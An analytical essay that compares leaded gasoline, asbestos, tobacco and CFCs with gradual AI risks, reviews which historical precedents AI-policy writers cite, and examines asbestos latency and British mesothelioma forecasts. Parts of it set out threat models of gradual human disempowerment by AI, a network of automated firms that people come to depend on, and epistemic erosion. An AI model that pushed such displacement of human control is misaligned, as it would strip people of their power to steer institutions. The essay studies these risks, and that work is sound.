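# Slow, Diffuse Technological Harms as Precedents for AI Risk

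## What slow, diffuse harms are, and the four standard cases

A slow, diffuse harm builds up over years and is spread across so many people that it can't be seen in any single event or identifiable victim. For much of the twentieth century, for example, lead from car exhausts lowered children's IQs by a few points in many countries, but no parent could have traced their child's loss to a particular road. An acute catastrophe, by contrast, does its damage in one datable event, such as the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station or the 1984 escape of toxic gas from a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India.

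The standard cases of slow, diffuse harm are leaded gasoline, asbestos, tobacco and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans). Some researchers expect the worst damage from AI to arrive gradually too. If they are right, people could use these cases as precedents to form expectations about AI or choose policy for it.

Nixon (2011), a scholar of environmental literature, named this kind of damage "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* and defined it as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". His main concern is that burning towers and tsunamis hold people's attention in a way that casualties a generation away do not, and that politicians and voters come to treat environmental action as critical but never urgent. Nixon argues this from examples, some of which involve both sudden and slow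 damage. One is Bhopal, where the gas killed thousands of people and the pollution will go on affecting the inhabitants for decades, according to *Rob Nixon*, a short summary of the book from Western Norway University of Applied Sciences. So "acute" and "slow" describe kinds of damage better than they describe whole episodes.

### Delay, spread and weak attribution

The definition combines three properties: a long delay between exposure and damage, the spread of the damage over many people, and the difficulty of attributing it to any one cause. These properties mostly occur together in the four standard cases, but they can occur separately.

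A harm can be delayed even when it has a single victim and a clear cause. In May 2000 the family of a senior London surgeon won £1.15 million for his death, at 47, from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace his disease to asbestos dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital. Mesothelioma typically takes decades to appear, but it is so rare in people who never breathed asbestos that the diagnosis itself indicates the cause.

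Damage can also spread widely with no delay at all. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another's sales and drove a trillion-dollar fall in the US stock market within minutes, an episode that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, uses as its small-scale model of sudden systemic failure. (Prices recovered quickly, so the lasting damage was modest.)

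An example of weak attribution is the severe colic that broke out every autumn in one small area of Devon in the early eighteenth century. The outbreaks closely followed the cider season, but decades passed before the physician George Baker found lead in the cider and traced it to the millstones that crushed the apples. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, add that clergy, mill owners and fellow physicians condemned Baker for his findings, since cider was Devon's main export.

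Delay, spread and weak attribution each disable a different safeguard. Delay prevents learning by trial, since a product can appear safe for twenty years and still have a large stock of committed harm, meaning future damage from past exposure that stopping now cannot prevent. Spread weakens protest, because no one person loses enough to organize, while the producer stands to lose a great deal. Weak attribution causes trouble mostly in the courtroom and the laboratory, where someone has to show that this substance and not another did the damage. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories of hazards, describes the resulting imbalance: the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of doing nothing are none of these. A precedent for AI could match on one property and fail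 on another, in which case it would support only some of the lessons.

### The four products

**Leaded gasoline.** Fuel that ignites too early makes an engine knock, which limits its power. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021). By the 1970s almost all gasoline contained lead, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Needleman and Gee's chapter describes US tests in 1933 in which gasoline with 20% ethyl alcohol performed almost identically to leaded gasoline. Engines released the lead in their exhaust, and people breathed it in or swallowed it with dust, soil and food. American cars alone emitted about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the early 1970s. Lead damages the developing brain at doses that cause no obvious symptoms, and researchers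 have also linked it to high blood pressure, heart disease and kidney disease in adults. UNEP estimates that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though it also led the campaign against the fuel, so the figure deserves some caution. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted this pattern in 1925, telling a government conference that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

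**Asbestos.** Asbestos is a group of minerals with fireproof fibres that workers can spin into cloth or pack around hot pipes. These properties earned it a reputation as a "magic mineral" (Tweedale 2001, *Magic mineral to killer dust*). Mining and handling release fibres fine enough to travel deep into the lungs, where many of them stay. Nellie Kershaw, who had spent seven years spinning asbestos yarn in a textile factory, died in 1924 at 33 with severely scarred lungs. The pathologist William Cooke found the fibres in her lungs and named the cause of death asbestosis (Newman Taylor, *The Asbestos Story*). The fibres also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, often decades after exposure.

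**Tobacco.** A cigarette is cheap, portable and delivers nicotine to the brain within seconds. Smokers value the alertness and calm it gives them, though part of that calm is relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes created. The smoke carries carcinogens and carbon monoxide into the lungs and blood. Lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease follow after years of smoking, and people nearby inhale some of the smoke too. Unlike the other three products, tobacco does most of its damage to the buyer, who chose the exposure, at least before addiction set in. In 1950, two studies, one by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain and the other by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, found heavy smoking much more common among lung-cancer patients than among other patients.

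**CFCs.** Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind tetraethyl lead, also invented CFCs. They replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants and were later used as propellants in spray cans. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, but this also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then sheds it and starts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned of this danger in 1974, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) uses their warning as its case study. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, causing more skin cancers and cataracts. Most of that damage did not occur. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the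 Environment (2013) give a UNEP estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, a figure that depends on a model of a world without the restrictions.

### When warnings came and when governments acted

*Twelve late lessons* explains that the European Environment Agency asked each case history's author for the date of the first credible scientific warning and the main actions that regulators then took or failed to take. The dates below come from asking the same questions about the four products.

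| Product | Introduction | First credible warning | First restriction | Decisive restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922–23 | 1922 | 1924, New York ban on sales (temporary) | 1973, US rule phasing lead down; last country stopped in 2021 |
| Asbestos | 1878, commercial mining | 1898 | 1931, UK dust regulations | 1999, European Union ban, binding from 2005 |
| Tobacco | 1880s, machine-made cigarettes | 1950 | 1965, UK ban on television advertising of cigarettes | No general ban; World Health Organization treaty of 2003 |
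| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1978, US ban in aerosols | 1987, Montreal Protocol |

Lead took 51 years to go from the first warning to the decisive restriction, tobacco 53, asbestos 101 and CFCs 13. These numbers are less exact than they look, partly because "decisive" covers restrictions of very different strengths. The tobacco treaty leaves cigarettes on sale, and the Montreal Protocol at first only limited CFCs. Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* records that ministers accepted the need for a complete phase-out in March 1989. The lead case also shows that an early restriction can have little lasting effect. New York restricted leaded fuel two years after the chemist Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service about a "serious menace to the public health", but the fuel was back on general sale within a few years.

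The dates of first warning are also open to dispute. British factory inspectors listed asbestos among the most serious workplace dusts in 1898, when it was already known to injure the lungs, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). Bartrip's *Too little too late* contrasts this with the conventional view that nobody recognized the threat until the mid to late 1920s and that earlier references were isolated. Counting from the later date, the asbestos gap shrinks to about 70 or 75 years, still the longest of the four. Hindsight tends to make early warnings seem credible. The European Environment Agency also concedes that most of its case authors took part in the events they describe. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote its chapter on CFCs, discovered the ozone hole.

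Two of the four cases involved a striking event, so they only roughly fit the description "harms without a memorable disaster" that people sometimes apply to all four. In October 1924, workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died after violent hallucinations, and newspapers covered the deaths heavily. In 1985, Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Neither event was the slow harm itself. The workers had been exposed to lead at concentrations far above those on any city street, which allowed the industry to argue that the public was safe. The ozone hole was a startling measurement with no death toll.

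### Two gradual risks from AI

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, firms that kept human decision-makers would lose ground to competitors that replaced them. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion in favour of further replacement, so the pressure to replace people would spread from one system to the next. This could happen without any AI system seizing or seeking power, and economic output could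 grow throughout, which would hide the shift. Kulveit and colleagues think the end state could be effectively irreversible.

Gradual loss of control has a different meaning in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), where lesser disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Lead and asbestos are poor models for that scenario because it ends in an acute disaster. They more closely match the version of Kulveit and colleagues, which requires no such event. But the match is imperfect because leaded gasoline did its damage without further invention, while gradual AI scenarios assume continued progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI.

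Epistemic erosion is a gradual decline in the ability of people or a whole society to form, check and share true beliefs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes it mainly to volume and imitation. AI produces plausible text and images faster than anyone can verify them, and some people stop trying to tell true from false. No single product causes this decline, and each decision to use one can make sense by itself.

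Accurate AI could also cause harm. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model in which accurate AI advice helps each user but erodes the community's shared general knowledge, which lasts only while people keep working to learn. In the model, modestly accurate AI leaves people better off on balance, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off. Below a critical threshold, the incentive to learn and the stock of knowledge can fall together. This result is theoretical, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that collapse follows only if people cut their own effort sharply in response to AI and the AI is precise enough. Under other parameter values, capable AI and shared knowledge can coexist in the same model.

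The damage from lead, asbestos and tobacco is documented, while gradual disempowerment and epistemic erosion are still hypotheses about where present trends lead. Comparing them raises two questions. The first is whether the four products are better precedents for these AI risks than acute catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Bhopal are. The second is what the products' histories show about why societies recognize such harms so late, even when someone has described them correctly near the start.

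## Which technologies are cited as precedents for AI

If the four products are good precedents for gradual AI risks, one might expect people who write about AI to cite them already, and several writers have compared AI to slow poisons. Nuclear weapons may seem to get most of the attention, but this is hard to check. There seems to be no published count that covers nuclear technology, chemicals, the internet and other candidates by a single method, and existing surveys answer narrower questions.

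The choice of comparison probably affects policy, though perhaps not by much. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. Most of the "virus" group still favored law enforcement, but by a smaller majority. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas cites this result in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), where he argues that analogies influence a technology at every stage, from early investment to court rulings.

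### What the surveys can show

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate. None of the four products appears in his summary table. The nearest entries are "environmental pollutant" and "societal pollutant (toxin)". The table includes nuclear weapons as an example of a critical strategic asset and the internal combustion engine as an example of a technology that enables many others, but it does not include the lead in the engine's fuel. Some entries, such as "usurper of human decision-making authority", come close to gradual disempowerment but are not tied to a past case. Maas describes the list as non-exhaustive and gives no frequencies, so it shows that some people think of AI as a pollutant but not how many.

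Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found them by searching research databases and the web for "artificial intelligence" together with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". The 43 works show that this literature is substantial, but not that it is larger than the literature that draws on tobacco or asbestos. All her historical search terms came from the nuclear domain, so a comparison would require the same search with terms related to tobacco and asbestos.

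Hatz also writes that nuclear models "appear dominant" in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophes and international security. She bases this on earlier reviews of such proposals, not her own count. She adds that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on other sources, including product-safety law. So nuclear history may matter much less in other parts of the debate.

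*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer explains that he chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply parts of their governance to AI. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from one another. This is a sensible way to evaluate current proposals, but the list reflects which precedents were already getting attention, so it isn't independent evidence about which are most useful.

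One of Vermeer's definitions would also tend to exclude slow harms. He counts an outcome as a governance failure if people broadly consider it bad and it results from a breach of existing controls. Leaded gasoline would mostly not qualify, because it did its damage over decades in which companies sold it legally and drivers used it as intended.

Two less formal sources discuss comparisons of AI to climate change, which is a slow, diffuse harm. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers seven prominent comparisons: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts were a common theme. Neither source gives a count, but both are evidence against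 the claim that writers on AI ignore slow harms as a class. However, the newspapers seem to have used climate change to convey existential fear, which has more to do with the size of the stakes than with gradual accumulation.

### Slow harms that writers have compared to AI

The most official use of tobacco as a precedent comes from a working group that reported to California's governor. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take the internet, consumer products and the energy industry as their main historical cases. They use tobacco to warn about companies that hide known risks and to argue for disclosure and independent checks. They state that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also note that the comparison is limited because smokers can greatly reduce their own risk by quitting, while nobody can opt out of AI's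 effects on society as a whole.

The energy case repeats the tobacco lesson, since oil companies modelled global warming early and accurately while stressing uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues also note that climate models show how individual decisions add up to a systemic risk, and they conclude that tests of single AI models can't replace simulations of their use at scale. This second lesson applies fairly directly to gradual AI risks, although the report leaves out AI's effects on work and concentrates on governing the most capable models.

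*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, uses lead as a model of the harm AI could cause. It sorts risks by who is accountable, and one of its six types covers damage for which nobody in particular is responsible. In its main story about this type, competing firms automate until a network of companies can run without people. The network becomes harmful so gradually that people struggle to act together, and by the time they agree that something is wrong, they depend on the network for basic needs.

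Critch and Russell cite agriculture as a regulatory precedent for AI. They write that small amounts of lead in food can cause mental health problems that accumulate slowly, even though nobody could notice the lead in a particular meal. If enough people suffer in this way, institutions that depend on mentally healthy members could break down. This second step is the most interesting part of the comparison because it connects many small injuries to a loss of collective capacity. Critch and Russell say the testing and record-keeping required by the US Food and Drug Administration prevent the problem today. That seems to give food regulation too much credit, since some of the lead people swallowed with their food came from car exhausts, which food inspectors didn't control.

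At least two well-known commentators have cited asbestos as a precedent for AI. In 2020 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that AI in health care, if done wrong, could resemble asbestos, which builders used for decades before its widespread harm became apparent. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute he directed, he also described how students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat and got Google's software to label it guacamole. This example supports the analogy only in showing that a useful system can have a hidden flaw. The right test can expose that flaw in an afternoon, whereas testing a worker soon after exposure to asbestos would have revealed very little.

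Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, is more interested in the clean-up. "AI is the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society," he wrote in an essay that Wilkins quotes at length in *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*. Doctorow expects companies to replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs. When investors stop paying for the models, he argues, the companies will switch them off, and by then the workers will have retrained, retired or given up. In his account, the financial crash would be sudden, but the loss of working knowledge would last for generations. Like Zittrain's remark, this is a striking image and not a worked-out comparison. It also assumes that AI can't do the work, so it doesn't cover the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI displaces people because it does the work better or more cheaply.

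The fullest treatment is Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), which compares AI to PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found signs that low doses enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen also argues that exposure to such chemicals raises the probability of harm without determining who will suffer it, so individual victims are nearly impossible to identify. She thinks some uses of AI work the same way. A candidate rejected outright by hiring software can see the decision, but people it consistently ranks a little lower may lose just as much over the years with no single decision to complain about.

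According to Bogen, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are mostly arguing for arms control and a small circle of security-cleared experts, while people who compare it to electricity want investment and few restrictions. She prefers the model of environmental health regulation, which has long dealt with small doses and uncertain science. She concedes that the fit is imperfect because the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas a minor tweak can change how safe an AI model is, and because limits on systems that produce text raise free expression questions that limits on a solvent do not. She also mentions that the documentary maker Arthur Jones has compared AI to the weedkiller Roundup.

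The AI literature cites CFCs mainly for the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that restricted them. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of readings for people new to the field, includes an excerpt by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on why the protocol succeeded where the Kyoto climate agreement achieved little. Sunstein attributes the difference to national self-interest. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and it judged that the opposite was true of greenhouse gases. The excerpt offers a lesson about treaties but contains almost nothing about how ozone loss builds up.

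### Conduct, treaties and the build-up of harm

The number of examples suggests that writers on AI do not neglect slow harms. But they may cite these cases more often for what companies did or how a treaty worked than as models of how damage builds up. The table sorts the comparisons by use.

| Comparison | Who makes it | Lesson about conduct or treaties | Lesson about how harm builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
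| Tobacco | Bommasani and colleagues | Companies hid known risks | None |
| Fossil fuels | Bommasani and colleagues | Companies hid known risks | Individual decisions add up |
| Tobacco | Critch and Russell | A powerful industry is hard to regulate | None |
| Lead in food | Critch and Russell | Testing and records prevent harm | Imperceptible doses accumulate |
| Asbestos | Zittrain | None | Harm stays hidden during wide use |
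| Asbestos | Doctorow | None | Removal takes generations |
| PFAS | Bogen | A company suppressed evidence | Small exposures raise each person's risk |
| CFCs | Sunstein, in AI Safety Fundamentals | A treaty works when it pays to join | None |

Five of the eight comparisons include some lesson about how harm builds up, so even the narrower claim is doubtful. The table covers only comparisons to slow harms, so it doesn't show how common such comparisons are. The difference is mostly in depth. Zittrain's comparison is a remark, Doctorow's is a line, and the lead example takes up one paragraph of a long paper. The California report gives tobacco a full case study, with dates, documents and policy conclusions, but that study is about conduct. Among these writers, only Bogen argues at length about how low-dose harm accumulates.

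Writers also seem to draw institutional lessons from sudden dangers, so it is not clear that slow harms get special treatment. Hatz groups the nuclear literature under four headings: the early governance of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Much of it concerns topics such as secrecy, arms races and failed treaties, and hardly any of that depends on the physics of an explosion. Hatz's selection somewhat exaggerates this focus on institutions, because she left out works that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks.

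### Three explanations for the attention to nuclear history

If a proper count showed that nuclear history gets far more attention than the four products, there would be at least three possible reasons. Whether anyone should change which precedents they cite would depend on which reasons were correct.

Vivid events are easier to recall, but vividness does not seem to be the main reason some technologies are cited as precedents for AI. Maas quotes the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who holds that people view new technologies through existing frames partly because of the availability heuristic, the tendency to rely on whatever comes easily to mind. Maas also reports an argument that campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines gained strength from their focus on gruesome injuries. But if vividness were the main factor, Bhopal would probably be a standard comparison for AI, and it does not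 appear in Maas's summary table, the seven prominent analogies, or Vermeer's four technologies. Asbestos, which has no famous disaster, significantly influenced early debates about nanotechnology, though the resemblance there was partly physical because some nanomaterials are fibres. AI has no such physical resemblance to asbestos.

Another possible reason is convenience. A datable event gives the researcher a before and an after, and a list of people who made decisions in between. Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for "critical junctures" at which regulation could have changed the outcome. This method works for tobacco, because warning labels and misleading advertisements have dates even though the damage does not, and it would naturally produce a study of conduct. So convenience could explain why slow harms often show up as stories about companies and treaties. But it can't be the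 whole explanation, because researchers can also build a case study from a slow, diffuse process. The AI Safety Fundamentals readings include a study of how electricity changed warfare, which describes the effects as broad, delayed and partly indirect. Electrification in America took off some four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, and the US Navy needed about fifteen years to integrate radio fully.

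The last explanation, and the most favourable to current practice, is that many authors choose sudden precedents because they worry about sudden catastrophe. Hatz's observation that nuclear models are most prominent in work on catastrophe and security supports this. So does another of the course readings, on the first years of nuclear weapons. It uses that case because many people saw the bomb as an existential risk, states were racing one another, and the science was complex and moving fast, all of which it presents as relevant to AI. The writers who chose slow poisons also mostly had slow or hidden harms in mind.

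Fit is probably the best single explanation for the choice of precedents in the academic literature, while recall may matter more in newspapers, but there is little evidence for either claim. Authors also copy one another. Vermeer's selection shows how a comparison can become a research topic because influential people made it, whatever their original reason. Even if fit explains the pattern, it justifies nuclear precedents only for sudden risks, so it doesn't justify citing Hiroshima as a precedent for gradual disempowerment. On the nuclear reading, the world saw cities destroyed before it tried to govern the bomb, and future technologies may not provide such a visceral example in advance.

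A better count could separate the explanations. Researchers would need to sample writing on AI policy without naming any past technology in the search terms, then record each precedent, the lesson the author draws from it and the AI risk under discussion. A keyword search for "chemical" would work badly because, as Bogen notes, chemical risk in AI policy mostly means help with making weapons. If authors choose precedents by fit, work on gradual risks should cite mainly slow harms. If it cites nuclear weapons almost as often as work on sudden risks does, recall or convenience is the more likely cause. Researchers could test between those two by comparing citations of smoking, which is well known but has no single disaster, with citations of obscure accidents that have an exact date and a thorough official inquiry. Smoking should appear more often than the accidents if authors rely on recall,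 and less often if they choose by convenience.

An experiment would avoid some of the copying. Participants could read about either a sudden or a gradual AI risk, chosen at random. Some would then name a precedent from memory, and others would pick one from a list that includes leaded gasoline. If people who read about a gradual risk rarely name leaded gasoline from memory but often pick it from the list, memory is the obstacle to citing it.

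Congressional testimony could also be examined for the precedents people cite. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The topics ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, so one could check whether the precedents witnesses cited changed with the risk under discussion. The results would need careful reading, because witnesses from the technology industry dominated the hearings and companies have reasons to avoid comparing AI to tobacco.

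## Asbestos and the delay between exposure and harm

Researchers have measured the delay between asbestos exposure and disease unusually well. They have an equation for how the risk of mesothelioma grows with time since exposure, and Britain has kept a register of mesothelioma deaths since 1968, so researchers can check old forecasts against recorded deaths.

### How the fibres cause disease

Cells in the lungs normally clear dust by swallowing it, but a long asbestos fibre can be too big for a cell to swallow whole. The fibre stays in the lung, and the tissue around it becomes inflamed and scarred. Asbestosis develops when enough scar tissue builds up to stiffen the lungs. *Asbestos Disease Initiation* models this process mathematically and also links incomplete swallowing to tumour growth, though this part of the mechanism is still a hypothesis. Tumours in the model keep growing after exposure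 ends.

Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure to asbestos and mesothelioma after about 40, according to Gee and Greenberg. They cite a 1979 study in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, while the two together multiplied it by more than fifty. Smoking does not affect the risk of mesothelioma, which can follow only a few months of exposure to asbestos, whereas most cases of asbestosis and lung cancer seem to require ten years or more.

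The delay is probably long because a cell has to go through several rare changes before it becomes malignant. In mesothelioma, asbestos seems to act on one of the earliest. The remaining changes happen by chance over the following decades, and the tumour then needs time to grow large enough to detect. Among former workers at the Wittenoom asbestos mine in Western Australia, the time between first exposure and diagnosis ranged from under 13 years to 58, with an average of 35.4. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, which followed the workers to the end of 2008, notes that this average will keep rising, because survivors were still falling ill more than 40 years after the mine closed.

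### Peto's model

The standard model comes from Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*. They studied deaths between 1967 and 1979 among 17,800 members of a North American union of insulation workers, and found that the death rate from mesothelioma followed a simple formula:

annual death rate = b × t^k

Here t is the number of years since a worker's first exposure. The constant b depends on the fibre type and on how much the worker breathed in and for how long, and k sets how steeply the risk rises with time. For men who started work between 1922 and 1946, the best fit was k = 3.20 and b = 4.37 × 10⁻⁸. Peto and colleagues thought the second decimal place was spurious and preferred to say that k lies "between 3 and 4". With k at 3.2, doubling the time since first exposure multiplies the yearly risk by about nine.

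The table applies the formula to 1,000 insulation workers. The last column assumes that nobody dies of anything else.

| Years since first exposure | Mesothelioma deaths per 1,000 men in that year | Total mesothelioma deaths so far per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 54 |
| 50 | 11.9 | 133 |

The workers' age at first exposure had little or no effect on these rates, but it did affect their lifetime risk, because someone who starts young has more years to fall ill. Peto and colleagues calculated that about 15% of insulation workers who started at 20 would die of mesothelioma before they turned 80, compared with 7% of those who started at 30 and 3% of those who started at 40.

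An exponent between 3 and 4 has a plausible explanation. If the risk from each fibre grows as the cube of the time since a worker inhaled it, the death rate after a brief exposure also rises as the cube. When a worker inhales fibres every year, these risks add up, and the total rises as the fourth power of the time since the first exposure. The data were not good enough to distinguish between the two exponents.

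The formula predicts too many deaths in the first 15 years. Peto and colleagues found that a different one, b × (t − 10)², fit those years better and later years just as well. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* describes a 50-year study in which the rate of mesothelioma in the lining of the lungs rose for 40 to 45 years and then seemed to level off. So the steep rise over the first four decades is well established, but extrapolating it much further is risky.

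### Harm already committed

An example with invented numbers shows why this delay is so harmful. Suppose a country uses the same amount of asbestos every year, each year's use eventually kills 100 people, and every death comes exactly 30 years after the exposure. When the first deaths occur, 30 years of exposure have already accumulated, so 3,000 people will die even if the government bans asbestos that day. If the government instead takes ten years to collect evidence and act, 1,000 people will have died by the time of the ban and another 3,000 will die afterwards.

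If use is constant, the committed harm is the yearly harm multiplied by the delay. If use starts at the same level but doubles every ten years, the committed harm is greater, at about 9,750 deaths by the time the first ones appear.

Real delays vary, so there are few deaths at first, which can also mislead people. If the death rate after a brief exposure rises as the cube of time, only a sixteenth of the deaths in the first 60 years occur in the first 30 (again ignoring other causes of death). Someone who looked at the toll after 30 years would see a small problem. The same arithmetic would apply to a slow harm from AI, provided that the harm lagged behind use and that stopping use could not prevent it.

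### British deaths and the forecasts

British deaths from mesothelioma peaked several decades after asbestos use did. Industry used asbestos heavily from about 1950 to 1980, and exposure fell quickly during the 1970s, when deaths were still rare. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, count 153 deaths in 1968 and 1,848 in 2001, so most of the rise came while use was falling or already low. Deaths then stayed at around 2,500 a year through the 2010s, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They started to decline only around 2021, roughly half a century after exposure did.

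The latest figure is 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, including 1,771 men. Over 70% of those who die each year are now older than 75. UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026) puts deaths from all asbestos diseases at about 5,000 a year, with about as many from lung cancer as from mesothelioma. The lung cancer figure is an estimate because lung cancer has other common causes, whereas mesothelioma is a signature disease of asbestos exposure, so researchers can count those deaths fairly directly.

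In 1995, when the toll was much lower, Peto, Matthews and colleagues predicted in *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* that deaths would keep rising for at least 15 years and more likely 25. The death rate rose with age in much the same way in every five-year generation of men, though its level depended on when they were born, so the researchers projected each generation forward along the same curve. A minister told Parliament that the report projected a peak of between 1,300 and 3,300 male deaths a year, compared with 861 in 1991 (Hansard, 1995). The main projection was near the top of that range, at about 2,700 to 3,300 around 2020.

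Male deaths averaged 2,091 a year from 2011 to 2020. The forecast was right that deaths would more than double and roughly right about when they would stop rising, but its main projection was too high by at least several hundred deaths a year because it overestimated deaths among younger generations. The forecasters expected men born between 1943 and 1948 to have the highest risk, whereas HSE now finds that men born between 1935 and 1939 have among the highest rates at any given age. Men born in the mid-1940s were only about 50 in 1995, with most of their risk still ahead of them, so the forecasters had to extrapolate from relatively few deaths.

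Hodgson and colleagues revised the forecast in 2005 to a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year, men and women combined, between 2011 and 2015. This was slightly too low, as deaths averaged 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020. Peto and colleagues predicted in *The European mesothelioma epidemic* that male deaths in Western Europe would rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 around 2018, and total a quarter of a million over 35 years. They used the same kind of generational model as the original forecast, so they may have overestimated for the same reason.

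These forecasts were good enough to act on, despite their errors, but by 1995 most of the exposure had already happened. Preventing the resulting deaths would have required action decades earlier, when people had warnings but no such forecasts.

### A century of warnings

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, gave the 1898 warning. She reported that asbestos dust had a "sharp glass-like jagged nature" under a microscope, and she described the mortality statistics that would prove its harm. Nobody collected them, although Gee and Greenberg point out that it would have been possible at the time. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory, and officials largely ignored him too. Some insurers in the United States and Canada acted sooner, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

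In 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, published the first proper health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 British workers and found asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked for 20 years or more, but in none of those who had worked for less than four. This was probably an underestimate, since they saw only people still well enough to work. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

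Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955 Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and his colleagues described 47 cases of mesothelioma from the asbestos mining areas of South Africa. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on waste dumps. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff reported on 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, of whom 339 had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. Insulation workers used asbestos products but didn't make them, so the British factory rules would not have protected workers like them.

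The three diseases were thus recognized roughly in order of how long they take to develop. This probably made early regulations look more adequate than they were, because regulators in 1931 were responding to asbestosis alone. New rules in 1969 still did not address the cancers. Asbestos also had benefits, above all in preventing fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that it could save more lives than it endangered, but the journal badly underestimated the deaths still to come.

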